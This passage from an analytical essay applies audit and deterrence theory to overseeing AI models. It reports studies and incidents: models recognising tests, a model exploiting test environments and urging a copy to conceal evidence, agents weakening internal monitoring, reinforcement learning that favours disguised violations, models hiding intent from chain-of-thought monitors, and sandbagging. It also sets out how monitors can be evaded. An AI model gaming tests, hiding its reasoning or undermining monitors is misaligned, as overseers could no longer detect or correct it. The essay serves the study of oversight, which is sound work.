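| Reports the value from two rounds earlier | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Adds 0.05 and uses a smaller sample | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
| Adds 0.05 only when no audit is due | never | never | never | never | never |

(The row on smaller samples comes from separate runs with a lower starting value, because the simulated firm shrinks its sample only when the true value is below 0.40.)

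Burnat and Davidson distinguish two failures. In a coverage failure, the firm misreports only in rounds that the auditor does not examine. In a granularity failure, the auditor examines the report but the evidence behind it is too thin to show that it is wrong. The auditor flags a report only if it differs from the true value by more than

$$\varepsilon+1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}},$$

where *m̂* is the reported value, *n* is the number of observations behind it and ε is any extra tolerance. The square-root term allows for chance variation, which is larger in small samples.

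Suppose the firm reports 0.50 when the true value is 0.45, and the auditor allows no extra tolerance. With 1,000 observations, the permitted difference is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, so the auditor flags the misstatement of 0.05. With 100 observations, the permitted difference is 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098, so the same misstatement would pass even if the auditor audited every round.

A minimum sample of 500 would reduce the permitted difference to 0.044 and expose the misstatement. The auditor in the simulation flags any report based on fewer observations, including those from honest firms with few cases to report. Auditing more often after a suspicious gap does not solve the problem. The simulated auditor noticed the gap of 0.05 and examined every later round, but the gap stayed within the permitted range each time.

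Extra tolerance has a similar effect. If the tolerance ε is 0.05, a misstatement of 0.05 passes whatever the sample size. In the same way, a car could emit twice the laboratory limit and still pass the first European road tests.

Frequent audits also produce false positives. When an honest firm's figures varied by chance, each audit wrongly flagged it about 5% of the time. Over four audits, the auditor flagged 16% to 20% of honest firms at least once. A stricter threshold cut this to at most 6.5%. But with audits every third round, the auditor then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a firm that reported the highest of five estimates.

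The benchmark shows which kinds of misreporting a given policy would miss. It includes no gains or sanctions, so it cannot show which strategy a firm would choose. Burnat and Davidson also did not fit it to data from real platforms.

### Keeping the schedule private

The firm that misreported only between audits evaded the four random audits because it knew which rounds the auditor had drawn. Burnat and Davidson then kept the draw private. A firm that misreported in every round was caught after 1.3 rounds on average. Another firm, which guessed four audit rounds and reported honestly in those, was caught after an average of 2.1. Both were caught in all 30 runs.

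The value of secrecy is easy to calculate. There are 495 ways to choose 4 rounds out of 12. If a firm misreports in 3 rounds, it escapes when all four audits fall among the other 9, which can happen in 126 ways. Its chance of escape is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}}=\frac{126}{495}\approx25\%.$$

If the schedule is published, the firm can misreport in 3 unaudited rounds and never be caught. The next table assumes that an audit always exposes a misreport, that each misreport earns the firm 10, and that the firm pays a single sanction of 100 if caught.

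| Rounds misreported | Chance of escape, private schedule | Average payoff, private schedule | Payoff, published schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | −23 | 10 |
| 3 | 25% | −45 | 30 |
| 5 | 7% | −43 | 50 |
| 8 | 0.2% | −20 | 80 |

Both schedules use the same number of audits and, as with randomised detectors, only the draw has to stay secret. The sanction must still grow with the number of violations, because otherwise a firm that misreports in all 12 rounds earns 120 and loses only 100.

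A fixed number of audits has another weakness if the firm notices each audit as it happens. After the fourth, the firm knows that nobody will check the remaining rounds, of which there are 1.6 on average. The auditor can avoid this by deciding separately in each round, with a one-third chance of an audit. The firm can then never rule out an audit, and if it misreports in three rounds, it escapes detection with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. The drawback is that the auditor does not know in advance how many audits it will carry out.

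Keeping the audit schedule secret doesn't help if the agent can recognise an audit when it happens. Volkswagen's cars would have passed even an unannounced laboratory test, because their software detected test conditions and fully enabled the emissions controls only then.

### AI models that recognise tests

AI developers often test a model by giving it an artificial task in which it could break a rule. The task may contain clues that it is artificial, such as a fictional company with hardly any records. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise such tests evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run.

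Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of the tests it does. If recognition rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured violation rate falls from 9.8% to 7.9%, although the model is no more honest. If it recognised 90% of tests, the measured rate would be 1%. Developers could easily attribute the fall to better training.

A model may recognise a test, and even remark that the task looks artificial, yet behave as it would have otherwise. Even if it breaks fewer rules in the tests it recognises, recognition may not be the reason, because the most obviously artificial tests may also give it the least reason to break rules. To find the cause, researchers have to vary how recognisable a test is while keeping the task the same. For example, they can remove the clues or tell the model that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes.

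An English court had to draw a similar distinction in claims against other carmakers. The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ between the test and the road. In July 2026 the judge instead required them to prove that a device was intended to make the car operate differently when it recognised the test, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England*. She found such devices in some Mercedes, Peugeot and Citroën vehicles but not in the sampled Fords, Renaults and Nissans. Appeals are likely. A regulator who cares only about pollution can act on the difference in emissions, but has to establish why they differ to know whether an agent is being deceptive.

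A more capable model probably needs fewer clues to recognise an audit, and a less capable monitor may not know which clues to remove. Developers could instead audit a random sample of the model's real work, so that the audited cases look like all the others. However, some of the most harmful violations may be possible only in rare situations, which developers cannot safely wait for.

### When a score depends on catching cheats

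Models can also break the rules of a test to get a better score. The research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment to obtain information about hidden tests or expected answers.

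| How METR treats a detected cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheats as failures, but it does not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Discarding the cheats left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting cheats as failures may underestimate a model that could also have solved the task honestly. Any cheat METR missed counts as a success and raises the estimate. If models get better at hiding their cheating, their measured horizon could rise without any improvement in the skill the test is meant to measure.

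METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI had shared reports of incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that this misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

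A weakness of this argument is that catching overt misbehaviour does not show how much hidden misbehaviour a monitor misses. METR acknowledges that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

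### Testing the evidence later

An agent that evades today's detector may still be caught by a better one later. Anti-doping authorities store athletes' samples from the Olympic Games and can retest them for up to ten years. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games led the International Olympic Committee to disqualify dozens of athletes, including medallists, who had passed the original tests.

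Defectors can usually adapt after they see what a monitor detects, as a spammer does when he rewrites a message that a filter blocked. Delayed testing gives the advantage to the monitor, because a laboratory can keep improving its methods but an athlete cannot change a sample he gave eight years ago.

Suppose the original test catches a share *t*₀ of violations. The monitor later retests a share ρ of the samples that passed, and the new test catches a share *t*₁ of the violations among them. Let δ be the weight that the agent gives to a future sanction compared with an immediate one. Leaving aside false positives, a violation does not pay if

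$$\bigl[t_0+(1-t_0)\,\rho\,t_1\,\delta\bigr]F\ge g.$$

With *F* = 100, *g* = 10 and *t*₀ = 0.04, the average sanction for a violation under the original test is only 4, which does not deter the violator. Suppose a later test would catch half of the remaining violations. If he gives a future sanction half the weight of an immediate one, the monitor has to retest at least 25% of the samples to deter him. If he gives it a tenth of the weight, even retesting every sample is not enough.

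The stored sample must also contain a trace of the substance, or no test can find it. The sanction must still be possible at the time of the retest. The Olympic committee can take back a medal, but it cannot fine an athlete who has spent his prize money and left the sport. The agent must expect the retest when he decides whether to break the rules, because an unexpected retest may punish him but does not deter him.

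The cars Volkswagen had sold since the 2009 model year were a kind of stored evidence, because each one still contained the software when regulators began investigating in 2014. Volkswagen could also still pay penalties. But some of its supervisors had already told engineers to destroy a document that explained how the software worked.

Developers can likewise keep records of what an AI model does and have a more capable monitor examine them later. The records must be detailed enough to show a violation, and the model must be unable to alter them. Later detection also cannot prevent immediate harm. If a single act gives an agent something nobody can take back, a better test years later may establish what happened, but there may be no effective sanction left.

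## Measuring oversight across a capability gap

A developer who plans to have a more capable monitor examine old records needs to know how far a weaker monitor falls short. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this with games in which one language model acted as the monitor and another tried to get past it. They measured some of their figures directly in the games and got others by extending the trends to larger capability gaps than they tested.

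### Ratings for two roles

The researchers paired the models in both roles and recorded how often the monitor won. From these results they calculated two ratings for each model, one as a monitor and one as an adversary, because a model that is good at spotting deception may be worse at deceiving. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. If the monitor's rating is *E*<sub>M</sub> and the adversary's is *E*<sub>A</sub>, the monitor wins with probability

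$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_M)/400}}.$$

Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the monitor's chance of winning. That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the adversary is 200 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points ahead.

For general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. They then asked how a model's rating in a game depends on its general rating *x*. They expected a line that is flat at both ends:

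$$E(x)=\begin{cases}E_{\text{low}} & x\le x_1\\ E_{\text{low}}+m(x-x_1) & x_1<x<x_2\\ E_{\text{high}} & x\ge x_2.\end{cases}$$

A model below *x*₁ is too weak to play properly, and one above *x*₂ plays as well as anyone can, so the curve is flat in both ranges. In between, each extra point of general capability adds *m* points in the game. With a slope *m* of 0.5, for example, 100 more points of general capability add 50 points in the game. A flat part is included only where the results justified one.

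The first test used a counting game. Two players take turns to say between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying only "1" and ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game. The weakest models often broke the rules, and their ratings did not rise with capability. Among stronger models, ratings rose in a roughly straight line until the programs played perfectly, then levelled off.

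The top rating was higher for the first player because the first player always wins under perfect play. Ratings on an oversight task could level off in the same way. Once both sides had reached their limits, a larger capability gap would make no difference, and the result would depend on which role the task favours.

### Mafia, Debate, code and Wargames

The main experiments used four games. In Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and the other five are villagers, who act as the monitors. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager. Each day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they remove the Mafia player before only one villager is left. More capable models did better in both roles, but extra capability improved the villagers' detection more than the Mafia player's deception.

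In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third judges which answer is correct. The debaters are the adversaries and the judge is the monitor. More capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. One likely reason is that one debater defends the correct answer, so better debating can help the judge as well as mislead it.

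In the code game, Backdoor Code, the adversary edits a program to add a hidden flaw, and the monitor tries to detect it. The edited program must still pass a set of tests that the adversary cannot see, which makes a working flaw hard to write. Adversaries therefore had lower ratings than monitors overall, but their ratings rose steeply with capability, while monitors' ratings barely rose. Stronger adversaries did better because more of their flaws worked, although they hid the flaws no better than weaker adversaries did.

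In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from the company that built it, and another plays its monitor. Each simulated month, both models send five actions to a third model, the narrator, which decides what happens and who wins. More capable monitors did better, but the adversaries' ratings stayed about level as their capability increased. The researchers had expected those ratings to rise, so they limited the number of actions and made the narrator stricter, but this had little effect. Engels and colleagues wrote in an earlier summary that the adversaries also improved, though more slowly than the monitors, so the level trend is uncertain.

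| Game | Monitor's slope | Adversary's slope | Who gains if both improve equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Steeper | Positive but shallower | Monitor |
| Debate | Positive | About zero | Monitor |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly zero | Steep | Adversary |
| Wargames | Positive | About zero | Monitor |

Why the adversaries improved in the code game matters for deterrence. Suppose a violation is worth 10 if it works and nothing if it fails, and the monitor is equally likely to detect it either way. If the share of attempts that work rises from 20% to 80%, the average gain rises from 2 to 8, and the monitor has to audit four times as often to deter the adversary, even though the violations are no harder to detect. A monitor that tracked only its own detection rate would miss this change.

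These games are a limited guide to real oversight. The models were told to deceive, and models trained to deceive might do it better. Training all the models this way was not feasible because many are proprietary and outsiders cannot retrain them. Mafia might also give different slopes with two Mafia players, who could collude. In Wargames, a player's success depends partly on what the narrator finds plausible.

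The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest one listed in the researchers' summary was a version of GPT-4o. The general ratings there run from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, and a linear fit may not hold outside that range.

### Chains of monitors

A weak monitor might oversee a much stronger model through intermediaries. People first use a model they trust to check one that is slightly stronger. If the check succeeds, they trust that model too and use it to check a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Adding steps makes each check easier, but every check must succeed, so each added step is another chance to fail.

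Suppose the slope is 1 for both roles, and that a monitor has a head start of *h* points over an equally capable adversary. If *n* equal steps cover a general gap of *C* points, each step has an Elo gap of *C*/*n* − *h*, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$\left(1+10^{(C/n-h)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

For a gap of 400 points, this gives the following chances of success.

| Monitor's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
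|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 300 | 36% | 41% | 33% |
| 600 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

Splitting the capability gap into a chain of smaller steps helps only if the task already favours the monitor. Without that head start, the monitor will probably lose at each step, and a longer chain requires more wins, so a single step is provably best. With a very large head start, the best number of steps approaches *C* ln(10)/400, where *C* is the capability gap. This is about 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

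Engels and colleagues then used the slopes from their games to estimate the best possible chain for a general gap of 400 points. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so its higher figure is only slightly better than chance. A monitor that flagged dishonest behaviour with 51.7% balanced accuracy would have a *t* − *f* of only about 0.03.

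The researchers predicted these percentages without running a chain. They treated the steps as independent and assumed that no rating levels off. In practice, a model that got past its monitor at one step would become the monitor for the next, where it could approve other dishonest models. But people could also repeat a failed check with a different method. The low figure for Wargames is probably due more to the weaker monitors' poor play than to the adversary's extra capability, since the adversaries' skill hardly changed.

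How bad a 10% success rate is depends on what the monitor is for. If one failure lets a dangerous system escape permanently, even 99% may be too low. With a 1% chance of failure each round, the chance of avoiding any failure falls to half after 69 rounds. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that the target in US rules for nuclear reactors is a core damage risk below 1 in 10,000 per year. But when a monitor only needs to make violations unprofitable, catching a tenth of them can be enough if the sanction is at least ten times the gain.

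### From rating gaps to audit rates

The Elo formula can be combined with the deterrence condition *a*(*t* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g* to show how a capability gap might affect enforcement. This is an illustration and not a result from the experiments. It treats the monitor's chance of winning as its true-positive rate *t* and assumes that it never flags honest agents. If the adversary's rating in the relevant task is *D* points higher than the monitor's, the audit rate needed is

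$$a=\frac{g}{F}\left(1+10^{D/400}\right).$$

The next table uses a gain of 10. Its last column gives the smallest sanction that would deter an agent if the monitor audited every case.

| Elo gap *D* | Violations caught in an audit | Audit rate needed if *F* = 100 | Smallest sanction if every case is audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| 200 | 24% | 42% | 42 |
| 300 | 15% | 66% | 66 |
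| 400 | 9% | no rate is enough | 110 |
| 800 | 1% | no rate is enough | 1,010 |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | no rate is enough | 10,010 |

With a sanction of 100, deterrence fails at a gap of about 382 points. In general, the limit is 400 log₁₀(*F*/*g* − 1). A monitor can compensate for a moderate gap by auditing more often. Once the gap is large, though, every further 400 points requires a sanction about ten times as large, and few agents have that much to lose.

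False positives lower the capability gap at which deterrence fails. If the monitor flags 5% of the honest cases it audits, that gap falls from 382 points to about 301. A monitor 300 points behind the agent would then have to audit nearly every case instead of two thirds of them.

The Elo gap *D* here is a gap in skill at a particular task. The adversary's slope, *m*, converts a gap in general capability into a gap in task skill. If the monitor has a head start of 100 points, a general gap of *C* points gives *D* = *mC* − 100. Deterrence then fails at a general gap of about 240 points if the slope is 2, 480 if it is 1, and about 960 if it is 0.5. If the slope is zero, as it seemed to be in Debate, auditing 16% of cases is enough to deter the adversary however capable it becomes.

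The adversary's slope in the specific task therefore matters more than the size of the general gap. Developers who can choose how a model does its work could look for arrangements in which extra capability does little to help it cheat. They would have to measure the slope for the actual task to know whether they had succeeded, since the slope varied so much between four fairly simple games.

The calculation is least reliable for large gaps, because the Elo formula assumes that the weaker side's odds keep shrinking tenfold for every 400 points. If a violation always leaves a trace that even a weak monitor can recognise, *t* eventually stops falling. If the adversary can imitate honest behaviour completely, *t* falls to the level of *f* and no sanction is large enough. A rating based on games between similar models cannot show which of these would happen.

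### Weak judges and stronger advisers

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) studied debates between strong models with a weaker model as judge, and Engels and colleagues based their Debate game on that design. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the encouraging results for debate come from tests in which the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. It also notes that when the judge could see everything, debate sometimes did worse than asking the judge directly. Debaters can quote the text to a judge who cannot see it, but quoting does not help a judge who lacks the skill to follow the argument.

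Jiang and colleagues therefore tested judges that were much less capable than their advisers. They used expert-level multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, and kept 620 on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate in which neither adviser could change its answer | 49.2% |
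| Separate arguments from each adviser | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the advisers could change their answers | 62.1% |

Judges scored much higher with all three kinds of help than on their own. One of the two advisers was right on each question, so picking between them at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better than that on average. Always following the stronger adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the three methods.

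The discussion format beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set, and 8 of these differences were statistically significant. Its advantage depended on how weak the judge was. With one pair of advisers, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lowered it by about 3 points for stronger ones. Apparently, a judge learns from watching two models attack each other's arguments only if it is capable enough to tell which attacks are sound.

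The discussions worked mainly because the advisers settled the question themselves. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The researchers assume the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly, and acknowledge that both formats are vulnerable if an adviser is dishonest. The 62.1% therefore measures how well a weak judge does with honest help and provides little evidence of how well it could catch a defector.

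In Xu's privacy test, a single instruction closed most of the shortfall, which suggests that some weak monitors only need to be told what to check. But nobody could write a short rule for answering Jiang and colleagues' questions. A developer might therefore first ask whether a simple rule can detect a violation, and use a judge only when it can't.

### When monitors share mistakes

Agreement between models is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers to a judge, GPT-4o mini. The judge was right on 218 of 367 questions. On nearly all the others, about 40% of the total, the advisers had agreed on a wrong answer even though one of them started with the right one.

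The judge could not have relied on the advisers' stated confidence to identify wrong answers. All four models in the study usually reported high confidence in the answer they kept or adopted, whether it was right or wrong. A human supervisor who saw only the final agreement would have had no reason to doubt it.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favour the answers of models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases. If this continues, a more capable monitor would narrow the capability gap but could miss some of the agent's mistakes because it makes the same ones.

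Shared mistakes can limit how much a group of monitors improves on a single one. Suppose three monitors each miss 40% of violations, and a violation escapes only if all three miss it. Then 6.4% of violations escape if the monitors' misses are independent, but 40% escape if all three miss the same ones.

| How the monitors' misses overlap | Violations that escape |
|---|---|
| Independent | 6% |
| Half of each monitor's misses shared by all, the rest independent | 21% |
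| Identical | 40% |

In the middle case, 20% of violations get past every monitor, no matter how many monitors the developer adds. Replacing one of the three with a monitor that makes different mistakes would be better than adding more, even if the replacement is less accurate overall. The replacement could be a model from another company, a simple program that checks one specific thing, or a person.

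A shared weakness is more dangerous if the agent can find it. An agent that is a copy or close relative of its monitor might predict which violations the monitor will miss by considering how it would judge them itself. It would then learn much of what a spammer learns from a test account, without submitting anything that could lead to a sanction. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues do not test this, because their advisers were trying to find the right answer.

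### How much people can review

People and language models make different mistakes, but people can review far fewer cases and may find them hard to follow. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, they asked whether people would understand the debates, as Jiang and colleagues recall. A debate could also become too long for anyone to read.

The limit on reviewers' time can be added to the deterrence condition. If reviewers have *T* minutes in total for *N* cases and spend *z* minutes on each review, the largest possible audit rate is *T*/(*Nz*). Leaving aside false positives, and writing *t*(*z*) for the share of violations that a review of *z* minutes catches, violations do not pay if

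$$\frac{T}{N}\cdot\frac{t(z)}{z}\ge\frac{g}{F}.$$

The monitor should therefore choose the length of review that catches the most violations per minute. Suppose AI agents complete 2,000 tasks a day, *g*/*F* is 0.10, and a 10-minute review catches 30% of violations while a 30-minute review catches 60%. With short reviews, the monitor has to check a third of the tasks, which takes about 111 hours a day. With long reviews, it has to check only a sixth of the tasks, but this takes about 167 hours.

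These numbers are assumptions, but they show how a capability gap can leave a developer with too few reviewers even while reviewers can still catch violations. If the agents' work becomes harder to follow and each review takes twice as long to catch the same share of violations, the developer needs twice as many reviewers. If the agents also complete twice as many tasks, the developer needs four times as many. Brief reviews may also produce more false positives, which take time to correct.

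Developers can have an AI monitor select which cases people see. This helps as long as the monitor ranks violations above most honest cases. Violations that it ranks as harmless would reach people only through random reviews like those Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

### Which model does the monitoring

The capability gap between AI agents and unaided people will grow in any task where models keep improving. Developers could keep AI monitors level with agents by using the newest model to monitor other copies of itself, but whether they do so depends on cost, trust and access.

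A weaker monitor can deter the agent at a lower cost, even though it has to audit more cases. Suppose a monitor as capable as the agent costs 10 per audit, and one that is 300 Elo points weaker costs 1. With *g*/*F* = 0.10, the stronger monitor has to audit 20% of cases, at an average cost of 2 per case. The weaker one has to audit 66%, at an average cost of 0.66. The weaker monitor remains cheaper until the gap reaches 382 points, when no audit rate deters the agent. A developer trying to save money may therefore choose a monitor so weak that it could fail to deter a slightly more capable agent.

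A developer may have to use a weaker monitor because it doesn't trust a stronger one, even if it can afford either. If it doubts that a new model is honest, it has the same reason to doubt a copy of that model acting as monitor. It may prefer an older model that has been in use long enough to trust. Suppose new models gain 150 Elo points a year on the agent's side of the task, and a monitor starts level with agents released at the same time. If vetting a monitor takes a year, the gap stays at 150 points and the required audit rate is about 34%. If it takes two years, the gap is 300 points and the rate is 66%. If it takes three, the gap is 450 points and deterrence fails.

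In this example the gap stays constant as long as the delay and the rate of progress do. It grows if models improve faster or if developers need longer to verify them, and both could happen if more capable models are harder to evaluate. Better tests of a monitor's honesty would shorten the delay and so improve detection, even if no monitor became more capable.

Access determines what the monitor can observe and what the agent can do to the monitor. A weaker monitor that can see the full record of an agent's actions may do better than a stronger one that sees only the finished work. The agent should not be able to change the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks. Ratings from Debate and Backdoor Code don't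 measure this kind of failure because an adversary in those games can only try to mislead the monitor. If an agent could prevent half of all audits, the developer would have to notice that half were missing and then schedule twice as many to deter it.

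## What penalties do to AI systems

Every audit rate calculated so far depends on the assumption that an agent loses something when the monitor flags it. A firm loses money and an athlete loses a medal, but it is less obvious what an AI model can lose. Developers and regulators can impose roughly four sanctions: a training update that makes the flagged behaviour less likely, loss of access to tools or data, shutdown, and a fine on the company that operates the model.

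A training update changes which behaviours persist in later versions of the model, whether or not the model fears the update or knows about it. A threatened penalty works only if the model takes it into account when deciding what to do.

Withdrawing a model's access or shutting it down can help even if it deters nothing, because a model that has lost its tools cannot misuse them again. Suppose a developer audits 25% of a model's actions, catches 40% of the violations it audits, and withdraws access at the first catch. Each violation then has a 10% chance of being caught, so the model commits ten on average before losing access. The developer also has to stop every copy of the model, since the others may behave the same way.

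A fine on the operator targets a company, which cares about money, rather than the model. The company then has to control the model by training it, monitoring it or telling it about the fine. If the company cannot pay the full fine, the fine deters it less, as it would any other firm (Shavell's judgment-proof problem).

### How training selects behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In a simplified version, each round changes the share *s*<sub>i</sub> of behaviour *i* according to its average reward *R*<sub>i</sub>:

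$$s_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{s_i\,e^{\eta R_i}}{\sum_j s_j\,e^{\eta R_j}},$$

where η sets the speed of learning. If the rewards are the payoffs in the earlier deterrence condition, violations become rarer relative to honest behaviour whenever *a*(*t* − *f*)*F* > *g*, although no one in the model is calculating anything.

The same process can favour disguise. Suppose *g* = 10, *F* = 100, and the monitor audits 25% of cases. It never flags honest cases, and it catches 80% of the open violations it audits. Disguising a violation reduces the reward by 2 and lowers that rate to 10%. The average rewards are 0 for honesty, −10 for an open violation and 5.5 for a disguised one. With η = 0.1, the shares change as follows.

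| Round | Honest | Open violations | Disguised violations | Audited cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 0% | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 15 | 19.0% | 0% | 81.0% | 8.1% |

After five rounds, the penalty has made violations much rarer, but most of the remaining ones are disguised, and further training makes these more common. The monitor would have to audit more than 80% of cases to remove the incentive for disguised violations too.

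If the model had never tried a disguise, the share of disguised behaviour would have stayed at zero, because training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. This is a simplification, since in real training an update that changes one behaviour usually affects related ones.

### Penalising visible reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an attempt to catch cheating by having GPT-4o monitor a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model had to complete unfinished programs so that they passed a set of tests, but it sometimes subverted the tests instead. GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, because the model often stated openly what it was about to do.

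The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model cheated less than one trained without this penalty and solved more tasks honestly. However, the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating, because the model had learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its reasoning.

The monitor in this test saw only the reasoning, and OpenAI notes that this restriction made the hidden cheating possible. A monitor that also checked the changes to the tests would have had other evidence. Still, the experiment produced the pattern in the table above with a real model. Total misbehaviour fell, and the monitor could detect hardly any of what remained.

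OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought. It found that light pressure could make models more capable and better behaved, but that developers would have trouble noticing when a model began to hide its intent. A company that does not want to show users the raw reasoning can have a separate model summarise it, which leaves the original intact for monitoring.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor through its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI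 saw no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in Astra's model card, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI had earlier welcomed models' poor control over their reasoning in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

These results do not show that penalties made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI says that preserving the chain of thought for monitoring is a core goal of its research, and it gives no cause for the decline in its overview. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. Several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, and did not necessarily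 blame it for Astra's results. Astra's greater general capability is another possible cause.

OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Either fewer violations or a lower detection rate could explain the difference, and the flag count alone cannot distinguish them. Fewer violations may well be the main reason, because the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which people told it to. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

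### Training the auditor too

A fixed monitor has fixed weaknesses that a model in training can exploit. Agarwal and colleagues instead train the solver and the auditor together and keep changing the rewards for both. After each batch of training, they freeze both models and measure how good the joint results are by the developer's standards. They then choose the next set of rewards using Thompson sampling, which tries each option about as often as it is likely to be the best, given the results so far.

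The developer's preferences can differ from the models' rewards. In a small demonstration, the researchers valued a correct answer at 1, a wrong answer that the auditor caught at 0.5, a wrong answer that it missed at −1, and declining to answer at 0.1. Without an auditor, an attempt with probability *p* of being correct is worth 2*p* − 1, so the developer would want the solver to answer only when *p* is above 55%. An auditor that catches half the wrong answers and never flags correct ones lowers that threshold to 28%, so better auditing lets the solver attempt harder questions.

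The main experiments used programming problems and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Training reduced hallucinations (plausible but incorrect answers) by up to 52% compared with the best baselines. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test, it reduced them by 32% compared with training on a fixed right-or-wrong reward.

When the researchers trained a solver alone, it eventually declined to answer almost every question. A penalty for wrong answers can have this effect because declining is the safest way to avoid the penalty, just as honest applicants stop applying when false accusations become too common. Training the solver with an auditor avoided this problem. But the result comes from one small model, so it gives little evidence about a solver far more capable than its auditor. Programming answers are also easier to check than most work.

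### Recovering performance that a model withholds

Researchers have also tried using a weak supervisor to train a much stronger model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) got relatively strong results with simple training on language tasks and poor ones with reward models, but did not settle how well such methods would hold up under optimisation pressure. Ryd and colleagues tested such methods against a model trained to resist. Their study concerns sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

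One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. A second team tried to restore the model's real performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming, using only ten answers known to be correct and either a weak supervisor (GPT-4o mini) or a very weak one (Llama 3.1 8B). The first team knew the second team's methods and could prepare the model against them.

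| Training method | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating the very weak supervisor's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating the ten correct answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Little or none in most cases |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

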